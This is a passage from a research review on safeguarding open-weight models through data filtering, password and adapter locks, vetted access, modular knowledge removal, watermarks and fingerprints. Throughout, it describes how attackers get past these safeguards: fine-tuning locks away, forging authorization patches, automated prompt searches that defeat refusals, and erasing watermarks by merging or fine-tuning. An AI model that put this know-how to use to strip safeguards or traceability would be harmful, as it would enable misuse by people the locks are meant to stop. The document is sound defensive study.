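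Even in biology, the strictest filter removed more than 8% of all documents in the main training data, and many of them were harmless. O'Brien and colleagues warn that this may affect the model in ways that standard tests do not detect, but they expect better classifiers to reduce the problem.

### Documents and tools

NTL researchers had little reason to worry about what information a user might give the model, because an image classifier can't use reference material such as a textbook. But a language model can use text that a user provides, and people increasingly connect language models to search engines and other tools.

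O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 multiple-choice questions with the help of another model, each based on the summary of a biology paper. The filtered models, whose training data was meant to exclude the subject, answered well when given the summary. Adding circuit breaking to filtering prevented this, and the combination was the strongest defense overall. However, no model withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned it and supplied the documents.

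It is unclear how much this helps a misuser. O'Brien and colleagues note that someone who can find the right paper could read it without the model. That is a fair point when the paper directly answers a simple question, but a model might also explain the paper to a novice or combine it with others. Casper and colleagues observe that human experts search for information in their field better than outsiders do, so a model that lacks knowledge of a field may also be worse at finding and using sources. To their knowledge, nobody had tested this directly in large models.

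Users of an open-weight model decide what text to give it. A company that keeps its model's weights private could instead train a model without the sensitive knowledge and provide documents containing that knowledge only to users it trusts.

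## Applicability authorization and keys that unlock a model

Giving sensitive documents only to trusted users is a simple form of access control. Ownership researchers have developed many others, because a company that sells a model wants its customers to have things that nobody else gets. These methods can control who runs a model, what data it works on, or which of its capabilities a person can use. Control over capabilities is the most relevant to misuse, since a vaccine researcher and an attacker may want different things from the same model. But most of these methods only hide a capability that is still in the weights. They can protect the public while a company runs the model on its own servers, but they lose most of their value once someone else has the weights.

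### Who can run the model

The simplest control is a key for the whole model. *Non-Transferable Learning* describes two versions from 2020. Alam and colleagues encrypt every weight with a secret key. Chakraborty and colleagues derive the key from the hardware of one device, so nobody can load the model without that device.

Tying the key to a device works well against a customer who passes on the file, but it does nothing to stop a customer from using the model to commit fraud. Unless the device hides the decrypted weights from its user, a customer may also be able to copy them while the model is running. Neither version suits an open release, because a developer who wants everyone to use the model has to give everyone the key.

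### What data the model works on

In the same paper, Lixu Wang and colleagues tie a model to approved data. They add a faint pattern, the authorization patch, to every picture the owner approves, then use the source-only version of NTL with the patched pictures as the source domain. The forbidden domain consists of the same pictures without the patch, plus generated variations with and without it. The model therefore classifies well only pictures that are of the right kind and carry the patch.

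A model that Wang and colleagues trained on patched MNIST digits classified 98.5% of them correctly. Its accuracy averaged 13.0% on unpatched MNIST and on four other digit collections with and without the patch. The model for MNIST-M was less selective, averaging 19.2% on other data. It classified 42.7% of patched MNIST digits correctly, probably because MNIST-M consists of MNIST digits on new backgrounds. The researchers expect even this worst case to discourage users, which is plausible for customers who need a reliable product.

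The paper leaves for later work whether someone could forge the patch. In its experiments the patch is a simple mask on the pixels, so a person who has the same picture with and without the patch could probably subtract one from the other and add the difference to any picture. Someone with the model's weights might not need an example, since they could adjust the pixels until the model's answers improved.

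In *Probe-Me-Not*, Ding, Zhou and colleagues (2024) address another way around such restrictions. Some companies sell access to an encoder, which extracts features from pictures, without its classifier. A customer can collect the encoder's outputs, called embeddings, for labeled pictures and train a small classifier on them, which is known as probing. Earlier NTL methods offer little protection because a few rounds of probing can recover the forbidden task. Their method, EncoderLock, changes the encoder so that embeddings of forbidden pictures are of little use to any such classifier. They designed it to prevent misuse such as autonomous weapons and discriminatory guesses about people.

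EncoderLock changes only the weights that matter a lot for the forbidden pictures and little for the permitted ones. It then trains a new classifier on the altered embeddings, as an attacker would, and adjusts the encoder again to defeat that classifier. In tests on digits, it changed fewer than 0.08% of the weights on average.

That version needs labeled examples of the forbidden task. Another version needs only unlabeled pictures. It uses a contrastive error, which is small when two altered copies of one picture have similar embeddings and different pictures have different ones. With L_S as this error on permitted pictures, L_T as the error on forbidden ones, and α as a constant, training minimizes

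$$R = \log\left(1 + \alpha\,\frac{L_S}{L_T}\right)$$

This rewards the encoder for keeping permitted pictures distinct and blurring forbidden ones together. The reward levels off as L_T grows. With α = 1, R is 0.69 when L_T equals L_S, 0.10 when L_T is ten times L_S, and 0.01 when it is a hundred times L_S. There is therefore little reward for blurring the forbidden pictures further if doing so makes the permitted ones less distinct.

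A third version needs only a description of what to forbid. A language model writes prompts on the theme, an image generator turns them into 1,000 pictures, and the language model revises any prompts whose results are too alike. Ding and colleagues tested all three versions on an encoder that was supposed to handle everyday objects but not military vehicles:

| What the owner has | Accuracy on permitted pictures | Accuracy on military vehicles |
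|---|---|---|
| No protection | 96.6% | 60.6% |
| Labeled examples | 94.2% | 11.5% |
| Unlabeled examples | 93.4% | 18.3% |
| A description only | 92.9% | 23.7% |

The last row is encouraging, because harmful examples are often hard to collect. But in many countries a developer cannot legally collect or generate child sexual abuse images. The restriction also affected more than its target. Every version made the encoder noticeably worse at distinguishing between weapons from a computer game, apparently because it no longer detected gun barrels. Its performance on ordinary vehicles and animals fell much less.

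Ding and colleagues assume an attacker who receives embeddings but cannot see or change the encoder. Their experiments do not cover an attacker who downloads the encoder and fine-tunes all of it.

### Keys that unlock a capability

Developers can also train a language model to recognize a password in its input. In *Secure Your Model*, Tang, Chuang and colleagues (2024) train models to refuse every instruction that lacks a secret key prompt. They report that attempts to bypass the lock damage the model's performance.

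In *Identity Lock*, Su, Gao and colleagues (2025) address the risk that a company fine-tuning a model on another firm's servers will leak its API key, the code that gives programs access to the model. They put a wake phrase such as "Hey! SylphicMind!" before 90% of the training questions and keep the correct answers. The other 10% have no wake phrase and are paired with refusals. After this training, most of the models they tested answered almost nothing without the phrase, but one open model still answered 14% of the questions in one test, and a locked version of OpenAI's GPT-4o mini answered 19% in a medical dialogue test.

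The model also responded to words that only resembled its wake word. When the wake word was "Vivid", the model answered almost every question that began with "Bright" or "Lively", and a third of those that began with the unrelated word "Spark". An invented name was safer, but "EtherealMind" still worked in place of "SylphicMind". Training had evidently tied the answers to a range of similar words instead of one exact string.

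These locks cover everything a model does. *Key-Conditioned Orthonormal Transform Gating (K-OTG)* (Khan, 2025) uses separate keys for general, coding and math questions. A small program scrambles the model's internal numbers just before the last layer, and only the right key reverses the scrambling. In a small test, the right key unlocked at least 91% of prompts and a wrong key at most 10%. Khan states that the scheme assumes nobody can remove the program, which is reasonable on a company's server but not on a user's own computer.

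*LOCKET* (He, Duddu and Asokan, 2025) describes a system that lets a company charge separately for features such as math, without using a secret key. For each feature, the company trains an adapter, a small set of additional weights that makes the model refuse that kind of request. When a customer logs in, the system attaches the adapters for every feature the customer has not paid for.

To make the refusals hard to bypass, He and colleagues look for the small change to the model's internal numbers that would most encourage it to answer a locked question. They then train the adapter to refuse despite that change. The resulting adapters are so strong that attaching several at once can make the model refuse everything. The system therefore limits their combined effect. If ΔW_i is the change that adapter i makes to a layer, ΔW is the sum of these changes, and ‖·‖ is the most a matrix can stretch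 its input, the system rescales the sum as

$$\Delta W \;\leftarrow\; \Delta W \cdot \min\left(1,\ \frac{\tau\,\max_i \|\Delta W_i\|}{\|\Delta W\|}\right)$$

Suppose three adapters each have a strength of 1 and all push in the same direction. Their sum has a strength of 3, and with τ = 0.8 the system reduces it to 0.8.

In tests with four features and three models, Locket refused all ordinary requests for locked features. It reduced performance on unlocked features by at most 7%, and attacks succeeded at most 5% of the time. The strongest attack, an automated search for prompts that get around refusals, succeeded 68% to 97% of the time against a comparable password lock.

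Locket therefore works well on a company's server, but it would not work in an open release, because the base model keeps all its abilities and anyone who has the files can run it without the adapters. The Locket paper claims protection only against black-box attackers, and it cites earlier work showing that people with the weights can reactivate password-locked features by fine-tuning.

### Access for vetted experts

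The same techniques could serve the public if access went to people with a legitimate need and not simply to those who pay. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) gives the example of a question about which features of viral surface proteins human antibodies recognize. The answer could help someone design a vaccine or make a virus that escapes immunity, and no one can tell from the question alone which the asker intends. An attacker can also break an obviously harmful request into a series of such questions, each of which looks like routine science.

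Wybitul proposes that the company running a model sort the model's outputs into categories and set a condition for access to each. In a biology example, basic knowledge stays open to everyone, gene-editing protocols require an identity check, and details of viral surface proteins require a biosafety certificate. An identity check would cost less than $2 per user.

The case for unlocking a model for verified users is strongest where a company currently refuses to answer a question for anyone, because those users gain access and nobody loses it. Wybitul argues that this need not reduce safety if verification is strict enough to deter "the overwhelming majority of adversaries". That may not be enough for biological weapons, where a single success could be catastrophic.

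Requiring verification for questions that companies currently answer freely would add some safety but inconvenience legitimate users. Using data on how people use Anthropic's models, Wybitul estimates that even a rule covering every question about pathogens would affect only 0.85% of queries. However, many of the affected users may be the biologists who benefit most from the model. Verification would also link people's real names to sensitive questions, and it could exclude researchers in countries that do not issue the required certificates. Wybitul suggests privacy-preserving records and manual approval as partial remedies.

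*SudoLM* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) presents a simple version that uses a key. It divides a model's knowledge into public and privileged, and trains the model on pairs of answers, one detailed and one a refusal. The model learns to prefer the detailed answer when a privileged question comes with the key, and the refusal when it doesn't. The key is ten random tokens that an authorized user puts in the system prompt, the instructions that come before a conversation.

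In one experiment, a version of Llama 3, an open model with 8 billion weights, was meant to answer medical questions only for authorized users. It correctly answered or refused in 99.8% of cases, and its score on a test of general knowledge fell only from 65.2% to 63.9%. However, the medical questions came from an online forum where patients consult doctors. The lock would therefore block the people who normally ask such questions, which is a serious drawback if the aim is only to keep a few dangerous facts from attackers.

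Liu and colleagues also tried 10 wrong keys at each of three lengths, and none worked. Guessing an exact key is infeasible, because a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁵ sequences of ten tokens. But the wrong keys were all random, so the test does not rule out that a near match could unlock the model, as happened with Identity Lock.

### Knowledge in removable modules

Wybitul also suggests storing each kind of sensitive knowledge in its own small part of a model. An attacker who disabled the virology part to avoid detection would then lose the virology knowledge too. Wybitul had not tested this idea, but Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, have since trained language models built in a similar way, using a method they call GRAM.

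A language model has many layers, and each layer contains a large block of weights that does much of the processing. GRAM adds several small modules beside each of these core blocks, one for each sensitive subject. If h_in is what enters the blocks, their combined output is

$$h_{\text{out}} = \sum_{i=1}^{N} m_i\,E_i(h_{\text{in}})$$

where E₁ is the core block, the other E_i are the modules, and m_i is 1 if a part is on and 0 if it is off. The core is always on. When the model trains on a virology paper, the virology module is on too. Training always updates that module but updates the rest of the model only part of the time, which was half the time in the main experiment. On general text, training updates the core and occasionally switches on a random module, so that the core works well with or without it. After training, the developer can remove most of what the model learned about virology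 by deleting one module from each layer.

Roland and colleagues trained models with 800 million weights on about 16 billion tokens of general text and about 40 million tokens on each of four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for a company's private code. They scored each model on a subject by the share of an ordinary model's training that would be needed to predict new text on that subject equally well. By this measure, a model without its virology module was about as weak in virology as a model trained without the virology papers, and its general ability was almost intact.

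GRAM's advantage over filtering is that one training run with four modules allows 16 combinations of subjects, whereas a developer who filters has to train a new model for each combination. GRAM also removed knowledge more effectively when only half of the training texts had labels. GRAM models without the relevant modules did as well on the removed subjects as an ordinary model does after 60% of its training. Filtered models did as well as an ordinary model does after 85%, because unlabeled papers on the sensitive subjects stayed in the general data. Roland and colleagues think that once labeled papers have specialized a module, similar unlabeled papers mostly update that module too.

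Much of the skill in predicting the text of a virology paper is ordinary English, so 60% is not as high as it may sound for a subject that has supposedly been removed. For the same reason, the measure is a weaker indicator of danger than the biology questions that O'Brien and colleagues used.

Fine-tuning on a removed subject restored about as little ability in GRAM models as in filtered ones, and much less than in a model made to unlearn the subject after training. But the attacker had only about half a million tokens of text, roughly a six-hundredth of what O'Brien and colleagues allowed, and Roland and colleagues expect a stronger attack to restore part of the removed ability. Among models of up to 5 billion weights, removal worked better in larger ones. Roland and colleagues did not test whether the separation survives the later training that turns a language model into a chatbot, and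 they warn that a clean separation may be impossible when harmful and useful abilities overlap heavily.

### Leaked keys, hostile experts and stolen weights

The table compares how these designs fare when a key leaks, when an approved user turns hostile, and when an attacker gets every file.

| Design | A key leaks | An approved user turns hostile | An attacker has all the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
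| Encrypted weights | Anyone with the file can run the model, unless the key needs a particular device | Can use everything | Needs a key or a decrypted copy |
| Authorization patch | Anyone can mark their own pictures | Can use the model on any picture of the approved kind | Can look for a working patch or fine-tune |
| EncoderLock | Has no key | Gets the same restricted encoder as everyone else | Can fine-tune the encoder (not tested) |
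| Trained-in passwords | Anyone can use the locked capability | Can use the capability and share the key | Can fine-tune the lock away |
| Locket | Has no key, but customers could share a login | Can use the capability until the company closes the account | Can leave the adapters off |
| GRAM, modules deleted before release | Has no key | Gets the same reduced model as everyone else | Has to teach the model the subject again |

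A leaked key is especially damaging when every user has the same one. SudoLM has a single fixed key, which Liu and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation. The developer cannot tell who leaked it and has to retrain the model to replace it. Even then, the old key still unlocks any kept copy of the old model, much as a leaked mask would permanently undo Private Mask Pre-Training. A company that checks accounts on its own server can close the leaked account.

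No lock can stop an expert who passes every check and then misuses the model's answers. But the company knows the expert's name and can record their questions, which Wybitul counts on as a deterrent. Separate permissions for each subject also limit the damage, since a hostile virologist would not get help with nuclear physics. The company can close the expert's account, but the expert keeps what they have already learned.

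Locking a capability and deleting it differ most when an attacker has all the weights. Passwords and refusal adapters hide a capability that the model still has, so the attacker only needs to remove the lock. Deleting a module removes the weights that contain most of the capability, so the attacker has to supply the missing knowledge. The same GRAM model can offer either kind of protection. If a company keeps the modules and switches them off for some customers, a thief who copies the whole model gets the modules too. Roland and colleagues suggest that a developer could delete the modules before an open release.

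That helps much less when training data is easy to find, as nude pictures are. If a developer used a similar method to remove nudity from an image model, someone could train a replacement module and share it with harassers.

A developer who publishes the core model also has to decide how to give vetted experts the missing part. In the 800-million-weight model, the virology module has about 49 million weights, or about 100 megabytes at two bytes per weight. If one expert leaked that file, anyone who had downloaded the core could add it. It would be safer to keep the complete model on the developer's server and let experts send it questions, but they would have to reveal their research to the developer and could not study or adapt the full model themselves.

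## Watermarks in model weights

A developer that sends a file of sensitive knowledge to 50 vetted experts could put a different watermark in each copy. If the file later turned up on a public website, the watermark could reveal whose copy leaked. Most watermarks have a simpler purpose, verifying ownership. For either purpose, the watermark must survive whatever people have done to the model since the developer shared it.

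### Marking a model and marking its output

Some watermarks identify a model, and others identify the text or images it produces. The survey *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models* classifies watermarks by this purpose rather than by where they are embedded. Several methods alter a model's weights so that everything it writes carries a signal, and the survey classifies these as text watermarks.

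To check a model's watermark, someone needs the suspect model, or at least a way to send it inputs. A victim of misuse often has only an output, such as a phishing email or a fake picture, which is enough to check for a watermark in the output itself.

A company that runs its own language model can watermark text as the model writes it. In one common method, a secret key divides the vocabulary into green and red tokens, and a small program makes the model more likely to choose green ones. A text with far more green tokens than chance would produce probably came from that model. But people who have the weights can run the model without the program, so an open-weight model needs a watermark in its weights.

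### A message in the weights

Uchida, Nagai and colleagues (2017), in *Embedding Watermarks into Deep Neural Networks*, introduced the first of the two classic ways to mark a model. The owner of an image classifier picks one layer and averages its filters, the small grids of weights that scan a picture, to get a list of numbers, w. The owner also generates a secret key, X, which is a table of random numbers with one row for each bit of the message. The j-th bit is

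$$b_j = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if } \sum_i X_{ji}\,w_i \ge 0\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

For example, if the weights are 0.2, −0.5 and 0.1 and the row of the key is 1, −1 and 2, the sum is 0.2 + 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.9, so the bit is 1.

The owner writes the message by adding a term to the training error:

$$E(w) = E_0(w) - \lambda \sum_j \big[\,b_j \log y_j + (1-b_j)\log(1-y_j)\,\big]$$

E₀ is the ordinary error, λ is a small constant (0.01 in the experiments), and y_j is the j-th sum mapped to a value between 0 and 1. For example, a sum of 0.9 gives y = 0.71. If the intended bit is 1, the penalty is −log 0.71 = 0.34, and it shrinks as training pushes the sum higher. Large networks have many sets of weights that work about equally well, so training can usually find one that also encodes the message.

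With a 256-bit message, the classifier's test error was 7.97%, compared with 8.04% for an unmarked one. Writing the message into a finished model without continuing its normal training had raised the test error to 10.57% by the time every bit was correct.

The message that Uchida and colleagues embedded in a model's weights survived fine-tuning with no wrong bits, and it also survived the removal of 65% of the marked layer's weights. Writing a second 256-bit message into the model did more damage, changing 30.9% of the first message's bits in the smallest layer they tried but only 0.4% in the largest.

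Even the damaged message would be good evidence of origin. About 177 of its 256 bits would still match. An unrelated model would match about 128, and its chance of matching 177 or more is less than one in a billion. But an attacker could repeatedly overwrite the layer or restructure the network without changing its answers, which Uchida and colleagues warn could make the mark impossible to detect.

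This method also requires the suspect model's weights, so an owner cannot use it to test a rival's online service. Someone who learns the key can also remove the mark.

### Trigger images

The other classic method needs only black-box access. In *Turning Your Weakness Into a Strength*, Adi, Baum and colleagues (2018) collected 100 abstract images and gave each a random label, such as "automobile". They added two of these trigger images to every batch of ordinary training pictures, and the model memorized the labels. To test a suspect model, the owner shows it the trigger images and counts how many of its outputs match the assigned labels.

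Watermarked models gave the chosen answer for all 100 triggers. An unmarked model did so for 7% of them with ten classes and 1% with a hundred. Watermarking hardly changed accuracy on ordinary pictures.

Adi and colleagues then fine-tuned the marked models in four ways, with as much data and as many passes through it as in the original training. Marks learned from the start of training mostly survived. Marks added to a finished model were weaker, and one attack removed much of the mark from the hundred-class model by replacing the last layer and retraining everything.

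A dishonest claimant could look at someone else's model first and then choose triggers that fit its answers. To rule this out, owners publish a cryptographic commitment to their triggers and labels before any dispute. The commitment keeps them secret until the owner reveals them, and the owner cannot change them in the meantime. Once the owner reveals the triggers, however, a copier could retrain the model to answer them differently. Adi and colleagues suggest keeping several sets in reserve, or using a protocol that proves the match without revealing the triggers.

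### Non-transferable learning as a watermark

*Non-Transferable Learning* watermarks a model by training it to work normally on ordinary pictures (the source domain) but fail on the same pictures with a faint patch over them (the target domain). On CIFAR-10, an ordinary model classified 81.7% of patched pictures correctly, compared with 14.8% for the marked model. Without the patch, both scored about 89%.

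The researchers tried six ways to remove the mark: fine-tuning all layers, retraining all layers with a new last layer, two fine-tuning methods that others had designed to remove watermarks, writing a second watermark over the first, and pruning the weights. None restored the model's accuracy on patched pictures, which stayed between 9.1% and 16.3% across eight datasets. Pruning mainly damaged the model's normal performance. On one dataset of house numbers, for example, accuracy on clean pictures fell from 89.0% to 56.7%.

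The researchers argue that ordinary trigger marks are easy to forget because the model has only memorized them, whereas here the model's failure depends on features present in every patched picture. That is plausible, but the attacks that later broke the barriers in NTLBench were not among the six. The mark is the same kind of barrier, so it may be vulnerable to them too. A copier who discovered the patch could also fine-tune the model on patched pictures with correct labels.

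Like trigger images, this kind of mark needs a commitment. Without one, a dishonest claimant could search for a pattern that happens to cause errors in a competitor's model.

### False alarms

How many matches prove anything depends on how many models the owner tests. Suppose a classifier has ten classes and the owner uses 20 triggers with random labels. An unrelated model matches each label with a probability of 0.1, so the chance of ten or more matches is

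$$\sum_{k=10}^{20}\binom{20}{k}\,0.1^k\,0.9^{20-k} \approx 0.000007$$

or about 7 in a million. The result doesn't depend on how the suspect model works. A model that calls every abstract image a frog still matches each label with a probability of 0.1, because the owner chose the labels at random without looking at that model.

If the owner has other reasons to suspect one particular company, ten matches are strong evidence. But a hosting site that runs the same test on two million unrelated models should expect about 14 false alarms. If the site also hosts ten real copies and the test finds them all, more than half of the flagged models are not copies. The false alarms may also cluster, since models derived from the same popular base tend to give the same answers.

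A longer test solves this with little extra effort. With 40 triggers and a threshold of 20 matches, the expected number of false alarms in two million models falls to about 0.0004. With 100 triggers, the owner could set the threshold at 40 and still expect practically no false alarms. A derivative model could then stop responding to more than half of the triggers and remain identifiable.

### Noise in a language model

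Language models have no short list of classes, but similar statistics apply. Block, Rakhlin and Sekhari (2025), in *GaussMark*, mark a language model by adding a small amount of random noise, ξ, to the weights of one layer. The noise is the secret key. To test a text y, the owner uses the unmarked weights θ to calculate

$$\psi = \frac{\langle \xi,\ \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y)\rangle}{\sigma\,\|\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y)\|}$$

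where p_θ(y) is the probability that the unmarked model would write the text, and σ is the typical size of the noise. The gradient, ∇, is the direction in which a small change to the weights would make the text more likely. If the marked model wrote the text, this direction tends to line up with the noise, and ψ is large. If the text has nothing to do with the key, ψ follows the standard bell curve and exceeds 2.33 only 1% of the time.

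This guarantee holds for any text written independently of the key, whether by a person or another model. It matters because people use such tests to make accusations. Block and colleagues mention a lawsuit over a Massachusetts school's accusation that a student had cheated with ChatGPT.

A detector with a 1% false-alarm rate would flag about 10,000 of every million emails that people wrote themselves, which is far too many for searching large amounts of text. A stricter threshold reduces false alarms but misses more watermarked texts.

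Casper and colleagues list GaussMark among marks that people detect by analyzing a model's weights. GaussMark adds noise to the weights, but its test is run on text, so it is mainly a way to identify output. The owner must also keep the unmarked model private, because anyone with both versions could subtract one from the other and recover the key.

### Fine-tuning, merging and quantization

People routinely modify open-weight models without meaning to remove a mark. They quantize them (store each weight with less precision to save memory) and merge several models by combining their weights. *Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs* (Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues, 2025) tested how well output marks withstand such changes. The researchers marked a version of Llama 2 with 7 billion weights, modified it, and used it to generate 100 passages of 200 tokens. The table gives the share of passages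 in which the test detected the mark, for GaussMark and for a green-token mark trained into the weights. The threshold allowed 5% false alarms, so a result near 5% means that the mark is gone.

| Change to the model | Green-token mark | GaussMark |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 99% |
| Quantization to 4 bits per weight | 98–99% | 95–97% |
| Pruning half of the weights | 98–100% | 91–97% |
| Equal merge with the unmarked original | 50% | 68% |
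| LoRA fine-tuning on math, 2,500 steps | 99% | 96% |
| Full fine-tuning on math, 2,500 steps | 55% | 66% |
| Full fine-tuning on general web text, 500 steps | 35% | 48% |
| Full fine-tuning on general web text, 2,500 steps | 22% | 29% |

Quantization therefore does little harm to the marks, although Casper and colleagues cite this study when they list quantization among the changes that can make marks undetectable. Full fine-tuning on broad text does much more damage, and none of the marks in the study survived it. Fine-tuning on math did less damage, partly because the marks were tested on continuations of news articles. They faded faster in mathematical text, the kind of text the model had just been trained on.

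Training the mark into a model with more text helps it survive fine-tuning somewhat better. In an experiment on the much smaller GPT-2, Gloaguen and colleagues trained the green-token mark on about 9 billion tokens instead of 40 million. After 2,500 steps of fine-tuning on web text, the test recognized 84% of passages, compared with 73% for the standard mark. They caution that this much training would be expensive for a large model.

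Scharff, Gloaguen and colleagues (2026), in *Making Open-Source Text LLM Watermarks Durable Against Merging*, addressed merging by simulating it during training, much as SOPHON simulates fine-tuning. At each step, they blended the model with its unmarked original in random proportions, then adjusted the model so that the blend carried the mark. With one popular merging method, this raised the detection rate by 25 percentage points on average and by up to 51. They used a stricter detection threshold, with a 1% false alarm rate.

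Fine-tuning alone still reduced detection from about 98% to between 15% and 25% on the subject of the new training data, and to between 28% and 40% on other subjects. These figures are for ordinary users customizing a model, so someone trying to erase the watermark could probably reduce detection further.

An owner who can query a suspect service may still detect a weakened watermark by collecting a lot of its output, since longer texts contain more evidence of the mark. An investigator who has only a single phishing email can't do this.

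### Tracing a leak

Uchida and colleagues suggested giving each recipient's copy its own mark, as did DeepMarks. Six bits are enough to tell 50 copies apart, and the other 250 bits of a 256-bit message can compensate for damage to the mark.

Early-access copies of models do leak. In January 2024, an anonymous user uploaded a large language model called Miqu to Hugging Face. Arthur Mensch, the chief executive of the French company Mistral, confirmed that Mistral had given this internal model to a business partner for early access, and that one of the partner's employees had made it public. *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models*, which describes the case, does not say whether a watermark helped to identify the source, so the case is not evidence that watermarks can trace leaks.

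Like fine-tuning, collusion between recipients threatens tracing. Two recipients who compare their files can see where the weights differ, and averaging the two copies would weaken both marks.

Output marks could in principle show whose copy produced a text, but the owner would have to test the text against every recipient's key. With 50 keys and a 1% false-alarm rate for each, a text that none of the copies produced would match at least one key about 40% of the time. To keep the overall false-alarm rate near 1%, each test would need a rate of about 0.02%.

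### Marks in a public release

When a developer publishes a model for anyone to download, every copy has the same mark, so the mark cannot identify a user. It can connect a harmful derivative to its base model, which may help a hosting site look for copies of a model it has banned. Enough of the mark might survive light fine-tuning for this purpose. In tests by Gloaguen and colleagues, both marks in the table remained almost intact after 2,500 steps of LoRA fine-tuning on math.

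Checking for watermarks faces a simpler obstacle with the image models that harassers share, because the uploaded file may not contain the base model's watermark. Someone who customizes a model with LoRA can upload just the small added matrices, for others to combine with the base model. The hosting site would then have to load the matrices into the base model and test the pictures it makes.

An output mark could show that a marked model produced a fake picture or a fraudulent email, but not who used the model. It does not implicate the owner either, because anyone can download the model and use it to produce marked harmful text.

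A watermark in a model's weights does not prevent misuse. A man who uses a model to make fake pictures from photographs of his neighbor can ignore the watermark as long as he keeps the model on his own computer. If he sends the pictures to other people, a watermark in the pictures could become evidence, so he has good reason to remove it or switch to an unmarked model.

Someone misusing a model may also find its watermark easier to remove than someone copying it would. Adi and colleagues call a watermark hard to remove if an attacker can't remove it and still have an accurate model. They disregard inaccurate models because such a model "is of no use in practice". That is true for a reseller, but a harasser who needs the model for only one narrow task can accept lower accuracy on everything else.

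It is also unclear how many open-weight models carry marks. Casper and colleagues read the technical reports for ten widely downloaded language models and several image and video generators associated with deepfakes, and found no mention of watermarks or any other way to trace a model's origin. Some developers may mark their models without saying so, since a mark is harder to remove if nobody knows to look for it.

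## Fingerprints and tests of a model's descent

Many open-weight models have no watermark, but a trained model still has distinctive features because its training started from random numbers that no other developer used. *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models* calls these features intrinsic fingerprints. They require no advance work from the developer and can identify a model even after hundreds of billions of tokens of further training.

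Many papers also use "fingerprint" to mean a query and answer that a developer deliberately trains into a model. This kind of fingerprint works much like the trigger images of Adi and colleagues, and the developer has to add it before release.

### Comparing weights and representations

The obvious way to check whether one model came from another is to compare their weights, but a copier can disguise the weights without changing what the model does. In a language model, attention scores determine how strongly each word affects the processing of the others. If H stands for the current representations of the words, and W_Q and W_K are two weight matrices, the scores depend on

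$$(HW_Q)(HW_K)^{\top} = H\,(W_Q W_K^{\top})\,H^{\top}$$

A copier can multiply W_Q by any invertible matrix and W_K by another matrix that cancels the effect. W_Q and W_K then look different, but their product W_Q W_Kᵀ stays the same, just as 6 × 2 and 3 × 4 both make 12.

HuRef, developed by Zeng and colleagues, therefore compares products of weight matrices instead of the individual matrices. *ImF* (2025) explains that HuRef relies on the directions of a model's weights, which stay fairly stable after the initial training. In *REEF*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested HuRef on models derived from Llama 2 and found that these directions do not always stay stable. In the table, a score of 1 means identical.

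| Derivative of Llama 2 | Tokens of further training | Raw weights | HuRef | REEF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 370 million | 0.999 | 0.995 | 0.999 |
| WizardMath | 1.8 billion | 0.025 | 0.999 | 0.998 |
| Chinese-Llama-2 | 13 billion | 0.013 | 0.500 | 0.997 |
| Code Llama | 500 billion | 0.011 | 0.255 | 0.995 |
| Llemma | 700 billion | 0.010 | 0.226 | 0.996 |

REEF, their own method, compares internal representations. It gives both models the same 200 questions and records each model's representation of every question at one layer. For each model it then makes a table, K, of how similar the representations of every pair of questions are. After centering both tables around zero, it calculates

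$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{\langle K_A, K_B\rangle}{\|K_A\|\,\|K_B\|}$$

where the top multiplies matching entries and adds up the results, and the bottom adjusts for the size of the tables. The score is high if the two models find the same questions alike. It doesn't depend on the order or number of values in a representation, so REEF also works on a model that someone has pruned to a smaller size.

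A high score is weaker evidence of descent than the table suggests. Models unrelated to Llama 2 scored 0.24 on average, which seems to leave a wide gap, but *SELF* (Zhang, Xu and Zheng, 2025) reports that REEF often flags independent models as derivatives. Two developers who train on similar text may well end up with models that group questions in similar ways.

### Questioning a model behind a service

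When an investigator can only send questions to a suspect model, methods such as LLMmap try to identify it from its answers, using a classifier trained on how known models respond to selected questions. Nasery, Contente and colleagues (2025) point out in *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* that such classifiers can only choose among the models they were trained on. This is a serious limitation when people publish new derivatives every day.

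Wu, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted Counterfactual Fingerprinting for Black-Box LLM Ownership Verification*, avoid the fixed list. They start with a multiple-choice question and pick an answer that the original model is unlikely to give. Using the original's weights, they search for extra text that makes it give that answer. If q₀ is the probability of the chosen answer without the extra text and q₁ the probability with it, they keep only questions for which

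$$\Gamma = \min\left(\log\frac{q_1}{1-q_1},\; -\log\frac{q_0}{1-q_0}\right)$$

is large enough. An answer that goes from 2% to 90%, for example, gives Γ = min(2.20, 3.89) = 2.20. The investigator then asks the suspect model the altered questions and counts how often it gives the chosen answers. Derivatives of the original tend to make the same odd switches, and unrelated models mostly do not.

Across four model families, a randomly chosen derivative scored higher than a randomly chosen unrelated model about 98.6% of the time on average. In three of the families the derivative always scored higher, so the figure for the fourth was about 94%. The method assumes that whoever runs the suspect model does not know the questions.

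### Implanted fingerprints

Instructional Fingerprinting trains a model to give fixed answers to private queries written like instructions. In one common setup, the owner has eight such queries and claims the model if any of them produces the right answer. As with trigger images, a thief can train away any response that the owner reveals as proof. The thief also runs the service, so they can alter answers before the owner receives them.

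Xiong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *iSeal*, designed their method for a thief with that much control. It works in four steps:

1. A registration authority picks a random key and uses it to build an encoder, a small network that turns text into scrambled numbers. The authority also chooses the texts.
2. The owner trains the model to recover each text from its scrambled version. The encoder stays outside the model, so a thief who has the weights does not have it.
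3. In a dispute, a judge scrambles one of the texts and sends it to the suspect service.
4. The judge compares the reply with the original text. An error-correcting code repairs some changes, and a close match is enough. The judge uses a different text in the next dispute.

They report that this verified ownership every time, on 12 language models and against more than ten attacks, including fine-tuning. Hong, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *From Bits to Beliefs*, got much less consistent results when they compared iSeal and Instructional Fingerprinting with their own method. The table gives the success rates they measured, with fine-tuning on three general datasets.

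| Model | Instructional Fingerprinting, unmodified | After fine-tuning | iSeal, unmodified | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 100% | 70–80% | 10% | 0–10% |
| Qwen3 8B | 100% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
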